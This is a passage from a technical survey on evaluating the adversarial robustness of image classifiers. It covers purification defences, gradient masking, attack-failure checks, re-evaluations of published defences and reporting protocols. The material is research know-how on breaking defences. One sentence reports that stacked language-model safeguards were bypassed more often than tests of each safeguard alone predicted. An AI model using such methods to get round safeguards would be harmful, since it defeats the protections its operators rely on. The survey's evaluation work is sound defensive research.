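Voting helped both purifiers, and DiffPure kept nearly half its accuracy with 128 reconstructions. But more reconstructions take longer. Purifying one image took 5.29 seconds for one reconstruction, 6.54 for 10 and 26.53 for 128.

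The attack stops at its first success, so some of the successes in the table may be due to chance. Even with N = 1, each step draws a new reconstruction, and a single unlucky draw may be enough for the attack to succeed. A vote over 10 reconstructions can also fail by chance. Scoring the final image again on new reconstructions would show whether the defence fails on it consistently.

The vote also makes faults in an attack easier to see. Against DiffPure with N = 10, BPDA left 72.27% accuracy under the vote, while an attack with exact gradients left 39.45%. DiffHammer concentrates on the reconstructions that are easiest to fool, because averaging over all of them can mislead the attack. Once the gradients were correct, this brought no consistent benefit over the plain attack. DiffHammer was 1.17 points stronger on DiffPure but 8.59 points weaker on GDMP.

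*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examines where the remaining robustness comes from by testing purifiers against an attacker who knows the random numbers as well as the model. The results suggest that the purifiers resist attacks mostly through randomness and have little ability to remove a perturbation. An ordinary white-box attacker does not know those numbers in advance, so the experiment is better evidence of how the defence works than of whether such an attacker can break it.

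#### Smooth perturbations

The noise that purifiers add easily hides changes that vary sharply from pixel to pixel. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. The attack passes the image through a chain of filters, which have separate weights at every pixel, and tunes these weights to fool the classifier. It limits how much the image changes using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity computed with a neural network, instead of limiting the change to each pixel.

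This attack left DiffPure with 2.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GDMP with 0%, even with a vote over 128 reconstructions. On ImageNet, with a vote over 8, no combination of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.39% accuracy. These results show that voting doesn't protect against small visual changes in general. Because the perturbations exceed the budget of 8/255, the results don't show that accuracy within that budget is near zero.

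*TARO* (2026) reports 0% for two standard purifiers under the same attack and presents a new purifier that was substantially more robust. Its designers ran these attacks themselves. They also tested it on images made to fool another purifier, but this was not a white-box test of the new one.

### CARSO

*Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023) describes CARSO, which combines an adversarially trained classifier with a purifier. The classifier first processes the image, and the purifier then receives the classifier's internal activations and random numbers, but not the image itself. The purifier uses these inputs to generate eight reconstructions, which the same classifier then labels.

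The designers chose a variational autoencoder, which is simpler than a diffusion model, so that an attacker could compute exact gradients through every step. They attacked the complete defence with perturbations of up to 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences and averaging each gradient over 20 random draws.

| Dataset | Classifier alone, clean | CARSO, clean | Classifier alone, attacked | CARSO, attacked |
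|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 86.86% | 67.73% | 76.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 68.06% | 39.18% | 66.65% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19% | 56.32% | 31.30% | 53.56% |

The CIFAR-100 result is hard to believe. The attack lowered accuracy by nearly 35 points when the classifier was used alone, but by only 1.4 points when the classifier was part of CARSO.

The unusual decision rule is the first thing to examine. If $l_i^j$ is the score of class i on reconstruction j, CARSO gives the class the probability

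$$P_i = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{j=1}^{8} e^{e^{l_i^j}} = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{l_i^j}\right)$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the designers averaged the scores or the probabilities instead, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely moved, but accuracy under attack fell to less than 1%. Nearly all the measured robustness therefore depends on this formula.

The formula limits the harm from lowering one score of the true class, but raising one score of a wrong class can still decide the result. This weakens the designers' argument that the formula makes it hard for an attacker to take over the result through a single reconstruction. Suppose seven reconstructions give the true class 3 and a rival 0, while the eighth gives the true class 0 and the rival 6. The sums of exponentials are about 142 and 410, so the rival wins, although averaging the scores would give the right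 answer. The designers also point to Z as a safeguard, but it is the same for every class and cannot change which one wins.

The double exponential can also make the gradient vanish. If all eight reconstructions give the true class a score of 5 and a rival class a score of 4, the sums of their exponentials are about 1,187 and 437. The rival's probability is then roughly $e^{-750}$, which a computer rounds to zero, so the computed cross-entropy gradient is zero even though the true class leads by only one point per reconstruction.

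The designers checked CARSO for gradient masking. AutoAttack's built-in checks gave no warning, whereas they flagged more than 99% of the gradients for a version that used a majority vote. Accuracy also fell below chance at a budget of 0.95, but this second check is weak because even a random start can destroy the image at that budget. A second attack, designed for diffusion purifiers, left CARSO with 76.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

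There seems to be no published attack on CARSO by anyone else. One could start by replacing each class's probability with

$$s_i = \log \sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{l_i^j}$$

This ranks the classes in the same order, so CARSO's answers stay the same, but the lead in the last example becomes 1 and the gradient does not vanish. An even simpler test would run CARSO, with its original rule, on the images that fooled the averaging versions.

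## What makes a defence look more robust than it is?

CARSO may keep its accuracy under attack because few adversarial examples exist within the budget, or because AutoAttack fails to find them. The measured accuracy is the same either way, so a tester has to look for signs that the attack went wrong, fix it and run it again.

### Gradients that vanish or jump

The gradient vanishes if the defence rounds its input or internal values, or if its probabilities saturate. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the loss stays flat. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) tests for vanished gradients on a few images before the attack starts, by checking whether the gradient has length zero or computing it produces an error. BPDA can replace the gradient of a rounding step, and computing the loss on the raw scores avoids saturation.

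BPDA can also make a defence look more robust than it is. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examines SABRE, which filters an image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The filter was already differentiable, but the evaluation code applied BPDA to it anyway, replacing a useful gradient with a poor one. Removing BPDA cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at 8/255. SABRE's designers then changed the code three times. One change added a rounding function whose gradient had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so PGD moved away from adversarial examples. In the last version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, and Carlini cut it to 4% by reversing the direction of every step.

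SABRE's published results already contained warning signs. PGD with 100 steps fooled the defence less often than FGSM did. On a set of spoken commands, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. SABRE also appeared to keep about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any image solid grey.

Gradients can also exist but change too abruptly to be useful, as they do in random defences. K-winners-take-all has the same effect without randomness. It keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which ones it keeps and make the scores jump. During the attack, the loss then moves up and down without improving much. Pintor and colleagues test for this by drawing 100 points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 from the image. They flag the image if the loss at those points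 differs from the original loss by 10% or more on average.

The remedy is EOT for random defences and averaging gradients over nearby points for others. Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all using a smooth gradient estimated from 20,000 small changes to the input, which reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.0% to 0.16%. For random defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest first attacking a version with fixed random numbers. If that attack also fails, randomness is not the only obstacle.

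### A search that ends in the wrong place

With too few steps, PGD stops while it is still making progress. The tester can double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Pintor and colleagues use a test that takes less compute because it needs only one run. They flag the attack as unfinished if the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255, though some defences have required a million steps.

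The tester has to vary the step size as well as the number of steps, because doubling the number of steps does not reveal a poor step size. In the earlier example with margins $1 - 3a$ and $0.5 + a - b$, PGD with steps of 0.25 jumps back and forth across the small triangle where both outputs are wrong, however long it runs. Steps can also be too small, as they were in the original tests of ADP.

An attack run from a single starting point may fail because that point lies in a flat region or leads to a poor local optimum. If accuracy drops when the tester adds random starts, one start was not enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten.

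The attack may also find an adversarial example but fail to return it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image of the search, even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, illustrates the problem on five images and a k-winners-take-all network. PGD from one of the four libraries left all five images correctly classified. A version that kept the best image left three, and averaging gradients over nearby points left one. Five images are too few to measure robustness, but they show that the first result was wrong. For a defence with several outputs, the image to keep is the one with the lowest score, as with restarts against a randomised ensemble.

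Default attack settings tuned on other models may work poorly on a defence with noisier gradients or a different range of scores. If small changes to the settings change accuracy a lot, the tester should keep searching for better ones. Running the attack on the same network without its defensive parts also helps. If the attack fails there, the settings or the code are wrong.

### An attack on the wrong target

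PGD can raise its loss and still fail to fool the defence. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search may end at an image that the defence still classifies correctly. The symptom is that the loss rises steadily while accuracy barely changes.

Tramèr and colleagues studied asymmetrical adversarial training, a defence with a classifier and a separate detector for each class. It rejects an image only if the predicted class's detector flags it. The designers' attack tried to fool the classifier and all the detectors, although only one detector mattered. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising that class's score and fooling only its detector. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%. A hardest-output attack on all the detectors would have had the same fault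 as the designers' attack, because it also tries to fool detectors that don't affect the decision.

An attack can also leave out part of the defence. The tester then finds images that fool the simplified version but not the complete one, which Pintor and colleagues count as evidence that the attack was not adaptive. Even an attack called adaptive can have this flaw. Mixup inference, for example, is a defence that blends the input with other randomly chosen images and averages the predictions for the blends. Its designers ran ordinary attacks several times and averaged the resulting adversarial examples, so they never computed gradients through the blending. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the blending and averaged the gradients, accuracy fell from 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

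### Checking the attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several signs of gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues turned them into routine checks. Each check compares two attacks when the evaluator knows in advance which should be stronger.

| Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|
| PGD lowers accuracy at least as much as FGSM | PGD can follow the gradient again after each step |
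| A larger budget never raises accuracy | The larger region contains every image in the smaller one |
| A very large budget brings accuracy to zero | The attacker can replace the image with one from another class |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack too |
| Random search finds nothing that PGD missed | Random search uses no information about where mistakes lie |
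| More steps eventually stop lowering accuracy | Otherwise the search has not finished |

Black-box attacks use only the defence's outputs or adversarial examples made on a substitute model. If they succeed on images where PGD failed, the defence's gradients are probably misleading. Evaluators should compare the attacks image by image, because an attack that is weaker on average may still succeed where the stronger one fails. For random search, Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples per image, on a hundred or so images.

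*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) gives an example of results without signs of overstated robustness. Accuracy was 76.31% after one step of PGD and 43.65% after 20 steps. It was 59.17% on adversarial examples from a substitute network. Accuracy fell to 10.70% at a budget of 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and zero at 64/255. A random search found no further adversarial examples, but it tried only 100 points per image.

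A failed check shows that something is wrong with the attack, but passing every check is much weaker evidence that the attack is sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studies a defence that adds noise to a network's weights and had passed the five usual checks. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients per step, accuracy was 44.50%, lower than without the noise.

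*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) identifies four further defences that pass the checks even though their reported robustness is too high. Their gradients are usable, but one term of the attack loss dominates the others and leads the search in a poor direction. The same can happen when a defence has several outputs and the gradient from one dominates the rest.

A more direct test is to give the attack a problem with a known solution. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) changes the defended model into a two-class classifier that must have an adversarial example within the budget around every test image. The tester then runs the original attack on this classifier. For one defence, the attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. After the researchers froze some layers correctly and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, it succeeded every time. Another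 attack, which ignored the defence's detector, succeeded 26% of the time. Some flawed evaluations still passed the test, so a perfect result doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough.

### Checks that a broken multi-output defence can pass

Two earlier examples show how the checks can miss a mismatch between the loss and the score. In the pair with margins $1 - 3a$ and $0.5 + a - b$, one perturbation can fool both outputs, so the true any-correct accuracy is zero, but the summed-loss attack fails to find that perturbation. In the pair with margins $1 - a + 0.1b$ and $1.1 - b$, the defence picks an output at random. Its true expected accuracy is 50%, but its measured accuracy under expected-loss PGD is 100%.

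| Check | Summed-loss attack, any-correct scoring | Expected-loss PGD, random choice |
|---|---|---|
| PGD compared with FGSM | No warning | No warning |
| More steps | No warning | No warning |
| Very large budget | Warning | No warning |
| Attack on each output separately | No warning | Warning |
| 1,000 random points | Very likely a warning | Very likely a warning |

For the first pair, the summed-loss attack always raises a and b by the same amount, so the second margin stays at 0.5 however large the budget. For the random pair, raising the budget from 1 to 1.2 brings the margins to −0.08 and −0.1, and accuracy falls to zero, as it should. The attack therefore looks sound, even though attacking the first output alone would have halved the accuracy at a budget of 1.

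Random search works here because there are only two numbers to change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and adversarial examples usually take up far too small a share of the permitted region for random search to find them. So in practice, a randomised ensemble can pass nearly every check on expected-loss PGD even when one of its members is easy to fool.

Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is also less useful for randomised defences. Gradient-free attacks often fail against them too, as Square Attack did against Boytsov and colleagues' ensemble, so a weak white-box attack can look strong by comparison.

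A substitute model avoids some of these problems. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) label training images with the defence's answers, train an ordinary network on those labels and attack that network. The attack needs no gradient through the decision rule, and the substitute learns to imitate the combined answer rather than any single output. They tested nine defences, including ADP and error-correcting output codes, with black-box attacks, and seven improved on an undefended network by less than 25%. If such an attack succeeds more often than PGD on a new defence, PGD is missing some adversarial examples. If it fails, the reason may be that the substitute is a poor copy of the defence.

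### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, presented a defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training. It has three main parts:

1. The defence makes copies of the image at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and scales them back to full size. It adds random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast, and the network receives all four copies at once.
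2. A simple classifier attached to each of many layers makes its own prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final layer barely affected the predictions from earlier layers.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions.

CrossMax limits the influence of any one output. It first subtracts each output's highest score from all of that output's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the third-highest when the outputs come from layers of one network. The table shows an invented example with three outputs, one of which is confidently wrong.

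| Output | Scores for true class and rival | After subtracting the output's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 0 | 0 and −4 |
| 2 | 3 and 1 | 0 and −2 |
| 3 | 0 and 20 | −20 and 0 |

After the first subtraction, the highest score for each class is already 0, so the second changes nothing. The median is 0 for the true class and −2 for the rival, so the defence answers correctly. Averaging the original scores would instead give the true class 2.33 and the rival 7.

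The same rule makes gradients less useful. Here, the true class's lead of 2 depends entirely on output 2, so the gradient contains no information about the other outputs. A small change to the image can make a different output decisive. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted this effect because it forces the attacker to keep changing targets, but it hinders PGD whether or not adversarial examples exist.

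The strongest version combined three such networks. Against the AutoAttack variant for random defences, with perturbations of up to 8/255, it had 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The best adversarially trained networks at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%.

In the same results, accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 37.32% after AutoAttack's second attack, well below the headline figure. This is probably because AutoAttack counts an image as lost once an attack succeeds, while the headline figure comes from classifying the final attacked images again with new noise. If so, many of the successes depended on noise that happened to favour the attack, which suggests that the attack had not found perturbations that worked reliably.

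#### Why the gradients seemed reassuring

Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce what looks like noise, but attacks on this defence produced recognisable changes. A pear gained an edge that divided it into two apples, and a cloud became a snowy mountain. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will be robust. Recognisable changes also seemed to rule out gradient masking, since useless gradients should not produce a recognisable apple. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), who re-evaluated the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, describe this evidence as perhaps even more convincing than the defence's resistance to standard attacks.

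But the pictures came from perturbations of up to 128/255, sixteen times the budget. They show that the gradients are informative over large changes, but they don't show that small changes are harmless. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced recognisable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers, using an attack that itself combined several resolutions with noise and random shifts. Ordinary classifiers are not robust, so the noise and the resolutions may explain the recognisable pictures in both cases.

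The designers checked for gradient masking by replacing CrossMax's final step with an average on a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that it would have fallen much further if CrossMax had been masking gradients. But both versions kept the random noise and shifts, so this comparison couldn't rule out masking by the randomness.

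#### The re-evaluation and its correction

Zhang and colleagues found that the defence's randomness and its way of combining outputs both caused severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss around test images to examine the surface PGD had to follow. In a unit test with a known solution, the attack succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness. They then used standard adaptive techniques to build a stronger attack that refined each perturbation over repeated rounds.

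The first version of their paper, from November 2024, reported accuracies near zero, which were too low because of a bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the bug to the code that linked the rounds. Within a round, PGD correctly kept every pixel within 8/255 of its starting value. But each new round started from the already altered image and measured the 8/255 limit from there. The largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and 20 rounds allowed up to 160/255. Comparing the final images with the originals would have revealed the error. Zhang and the paper's senior author, Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

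Zhang and colleagues published corrected figures in February 2025:

| Dataset | Accuracy before the new attack | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | near zero | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | near zero | 14% |

After the correction, the defence still has some measured robustness, but far less than its designers reported. Fort objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a weak demonstration model. With a stronger version that used all 54 layers of its network, Fort measured robustness of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. This result, which Fort calls preliminary, is also well below 48%.

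Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because people see the same wrong class as the model. His evidence is two attacked images shown at a lecture, where the audience chose from a short list of classes and mostly agreed with the model. This shows that a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what people see in a tiny picture, but not how often that happens, so it cannot explain the fall from 48% to 14%.

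### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, few papers on defences included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

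The thirteen defences are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas. But they did not choose them by outcome, and they included every defence they had initially selected. Accuracy did not fall to zero for every defence. For example, the accuracy of a combination of robust detectors fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training.

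Existing attack methods were enough. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others had built attacks that were too complicated. For example, the defence with random encoder-decoder models computed four loss terms for each class, and its designers' attack optimised everything at once. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four had much influence on the class scores. They attacked that term, matching the resulting scores to those of clean images to avoid detection, and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1%.

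A fixed set of attacks cannot solve the problem, because someone can build a defence that stops any given attack without being robust. AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. They advise starting with plain gradient descent through the whole defence and adding complexity only when that fails, since each extra component can introduce errors. Two of them, Carlini and Tramèr, also helped develop the attack whose 20 rounds exceeded the budget.

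## What must a fair robustness report contain?

Fort found the error in Zhang and colleagues' first attack by tracing it through their code. Readers can check an attack this way only if the designers or attackers publish their code and the altered images. Readers also need to know what the testers counted as a success, and whether they decided this before seeing the results.

### A protocol for two outputs

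The following steps suit a classifier with two outputs. Testers can extend them to more.

1. State the threat model: the dataset, the kind and size of perturbation, what the attacker knows, and how many tries the attacker gets per image.
2. Fix the decision rule and the matching score, including how refusals count.
3. Attack output 1, output 2, the summed loss, the largest margin and the answer that the decision rule actually gives. Compute gradients through every part of the defence, use several random starts, and add steps until accuracy stops falling.
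4. Add transfer attacks from a substitute model and a black-box attack such as Square Attack.
5. Run the checks for failed attacks, and repair any attack that fails one.
6. Save every perturbation, run the complete defence on each one, and count an image as robust only if it survives them all.
7. Publish the altered images, the code, the trained weights, the random seeds and the versions of all software libraries.

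The first two steps come before any attack because a designer who chooses the scoring rule afterwards can pick the one that gives the better result. One run of Ge and colleagues' two-stream defence gave a robust accuracy of either 0% or 98.5%, depending on how the tester counts refusals.

PGD can fail on the loss that matches the score and succeed on another, although in theory the matching loss should be enough for step 3. In Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' tests, the strongest attack also varied between ensembles. Testing the parts of a defence separately is no substitute for attacking the whole. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured stacks of language-model safeguards as ensembles. Wherever they had enough data to compare, estimates of attack success based on testing each safeguard separately were lower than the attack success on the full stack.

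Step 7 matters because code often stops working. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers that described a defence and linked to code. After a few hours of work on each, they could reproduce only 46, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. Altered images stay usable for longer, and anyone who can run the defence can confirm in minutes, without repeating the attack, that each image stays within the budget and produces a wrong answer.

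### The worst result for each image

An attacker with one particular image can try every attack on it and keep whichever works. The tester should therefore take the lowest score for each image first and average afterwards. If $S$ is the score of the complete defence and $\delta_{j,a}$ is the perturbation that attack $a$ found for image $j$, the measured robust accuracy on $n$ images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{a}\, S(x_j + \delta_{j,a})$$

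Averaging first and then reporting the most successful attack always gives the same figure or a higher one. The table below uses invented data to show which outputs remain correct on five images under four attacks.

| Image | Attack on output 1 | Attack on output 2 | Summed loss | Hardest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | none | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | none |
| C | none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
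| E | both | both | both | both |

Under any-correct scoring, no single attack reduces accuracy below 80%. But a different attack succeeds on each of images A, B and C, so the correct figure is 40%. With random choice, the best single attack reduces accuracy to 50%, while taking the worst result for each image gives 30%.

Image D survives under any-correct scoring because no single perturbation fools both of its outputs. A tester who combined the results output by output would wrongly report the all-correct score of 20%.

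Combining attacks lowers measured accuracy less when the attacks are similar. On one CIFAR-100 network, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 45.10% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, 44.51% under its targeted version, and 44.31% when they counted only images classified correctly under both. Attacks on different outputs of a defence search in quite different directions, so combining them may lower accuracy much more.

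Existing tools need a small change to attack defences with several outputs. The code in SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles* runs PGD several times and, for each image, keeps the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy loss. For these defences, it would need to keep the one with the lowest score instead.

### Choosing a fair baseline

A defence and its baseline should be tested on the same images, with the same perturbation budget and the same number of permitted answers. If the two-output defence is scored as correct when either answer is right, the single model should also get two guesses, and the attack on it should try to make both wrong. The tester should also use the same number of attack steps for both, although each step against the two-output defence takes more computation.

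Computation is harder to match. An ensemble of five networks needs about five times as much computation per answer as one of its members. Beating a single member therefore proves little about the value of several outputs, because a designer could have used the same computation for one larger network.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked two sizes of the same adversarially trained network with perturbations of up to 8/255. The larger one took about five times as long to attack, which is a rough guide to how much more computation it needs.

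| Dataset | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.29% | 70.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.81% | 42.70% |

An ensemble that averages five of the smaller networks would therefore have to gain more than three points before its several outputs gave it a clear advantage. Yang and colleagues gained only 0.7 points by going from three adversarially trained members to eight, though with much smaller networks and a different attack.

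Two systems that use the same amount of one resource can use different amounts of another. A randomised ensemble matches a single network in computation per answer, but the designer has to train and store all the members. A purifier may use a small classifier but run a very large generative model before it. The report should give training computation, computation per answer and memory separately, and state which of them are equal in the comparison.

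### Sampling error

Test images are a sample, so the measured accuracy would differ somewhat on another set. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 percentage points on 256 images, ±3 on 1,000 and ±1 on 10,000. This interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling the test images. If the attack missed many adversarial examples, the true robust accuracy can be far below the interval.

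Two defences tested on the same images allow a sharper comparison, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the first defence gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with an interval of

$$\pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose b is 60 and c is 30 on 1,000 images. The first defence leads by 3 points, with a margin of error of 1.9 points, so the lead is probably real. If b is 200 and c is 170, the lead is still 3 points, but the margin of error is 3.8 points, so there may be no difference.

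*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports intervals for each defence's accuracy and for the differences between defences. It tests image purifiers for AI agents on only 60 attacked inputs, using an attacker who does not know the defence. One purifier had 75.0% accuracy (interval 63.3% to 85.0%) and another had 56.7% (43.3% to 68.3%). These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 8.3 to 30.0 points, excludes zero. For two versions of a third purifier, the difference was 3.3 points (−1.7 to 9.2), so 60 inputs were too few to tell them apart.

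#### Extra requirements for randomised defences

A randomised defence adds a second source of error, unless it has few enough members for the tester to run them all and calculate the expected accuracy exactly. The report should state how many runs the attack averaged to estimate each gradient, how many runs the tester used for the final score, and whether the attacker may resubmit an image.

Taking the worst result per image can also understate the accuracy of a randomised defence. Suppose five attacks each leave a true accuracy of 50% on some image, and the tester runs the defence ten times on each of the five perturbations. By chance, the lowest of the five results averages about 32%, which understates the defence's accuracy by 18 percentage points. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest perturbation with one set of runs and then measuring the defence's accuracy on it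 with a fresh set. The reported accuracy is still for the strongest attack the tester could identify, but it no longer comes from the runs used to select that attack.

### Why one budget can mislead

In Yang and colleagues' tests, adding DVERGE to adversarial training helped slightly at a budget of 0.01 but did harm at 0.03. A report with only one of these budgets would omit either the benefit or the harm.

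A curve of accuracy against budget shows both. The tester could run PGD separately at each budget, but a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve at once. It looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. If $d_j$ is the size of the smallest one found for image $j$, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[d_j > \varepsilon\right]$$

A clean image that the model gets wrong has $d_j = 0$, so the curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows.

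Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine several such attacks and keep the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. This again gives the worst result per image, but for every perturbation budget at once. Their algorithm divides a fixed number of passes through the model among the attacks. It starts with no passes assigned and repeatedly adds them where they improve the estimate most per pass. They chose the division using 17 robust models and tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

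For per-pixel limits, the combination with 12,000 passes came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known curve on 10 of the 13 models. At 8/255 alone, AutoAttack's usual budget, the combination was at least as strong on only 5 models, and AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average. The combination therefore adds little for someone who needs only that figure. Its advantage is in the rest of the curve and in perturbations measured by Euclidean size. For Euclidean size, it matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models, even at the usual budget for that measure.

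The choice of budget affected the rankings. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and another kept 58.9%. At larger budgets the order reversed, and the second network had slightly more area under its curve. All ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places as the per-pixel budget varied. Some of these moves may mean little, since three of the models were within one point of each other at the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair whose curves crossed above the standard per-pixel budget, so most of the reordering seems to happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more.

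They rank defences by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary defence that does as well on each image as the best of the models tested. This avoids choosing a budget, but the ranking can depend on very large perturbations that matter little in practice. As they acknowledge, the area does not show where along the curve a defence is robust, so it is safer to publish the curve itself.

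More attack computation can only lower a defence's measured curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with fewer passes first. If its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, further attacks cannot raise it above that older curve. This settles the comparison only if the attacks work on the older defence. Their attack collection contains only white-box gradient attacks, and they say it does not fairly test defences that mask gradients. Many defences with several outputs mask gradients, so a tester would have to add black-box and adaptive attacks.

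With several outputs, the curve also depends on the scoring rule. In the two-pixel example, the image counts as robust up to a budget of about 0.12 under all-correct scoring and about 0.23 under any-correct scoring. A minimum-norm attack can produce either curve if the tester changes its success criterion from "the answer is wrong" to "any output is wrong" for all-correct scoring, or "every output is wrong" for any-correct scoring.

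### Joint certification

Attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and a proof can add a lower bound. For defences with several outputs, *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) extended proof methods for single networks to whole ensembles.

Jonas and Evans's main method calculates a region that contains every set of scores the network could produce for any permitted perturbation. If the true class has the highest score everywhere in that region, no attack within the budget can succeed. The region also includes scores the network cannot produce, so the method can fail to certify a robust image. Averaging the members' scores is linear, so Jonas and Evans can add it as a final layer and treat the ensemble as one large network.

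They also consider an ensemble that answers only when all its members agree and otherwise rejects the image. This ensemble fails if one perturbation makes every member give the same wrong class. A certificate for the averaged ensemble rules this out. If the true class has a higher average score than a rival, at least one member also scores it higher, so the members cannot all choose that rival.

This doesn't prove that any member is right. In the earlier example with three classes, two members were wrong in different ways while their average was right. The certificate for unanimous ensembles therefore gives no lower bound on any-correct accuracy when there are more than two classes. Certifying each member separately gives a lower bound for each scoring rule. An input counts as correct under any-correct scoring if at least one member is certified, and under all-correct scoring if every member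 is. Under random choice, its score is at least the total probability of choosing a certified member. These bounds may be far too low because they ignore how hard it is to fool several members at once.

Jonas and Evans trained ensemble members to resist attacks on different digits in MNIST and certified them at a budget of 0.1. The table gives the best averaged result for each ensemble size and the results for the same members when they must agree.

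| Members | Certified, averaged | Certified, must agree | Clean images rejected when they must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | – | – |
| 2 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 85.3% | 84.1% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 85.4% | 9.7% |

The members were specialists. In the group of ten, the network trained to protect the digit 3 had a certified accuracy of 84.2% on that digit but 8.5% across all digits. The combined group had a far higher certified accuracy than any single member.

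The comparison with the single model is not entirely fair. Each member had the same design as that model, so the ensemble of ten used about ten times as much computation, and Jonas and Evans did not certify a single network of that size. Going from five members to ten added only 0.3 points. Certifying five members separately proved almost nothing about their majority vote.

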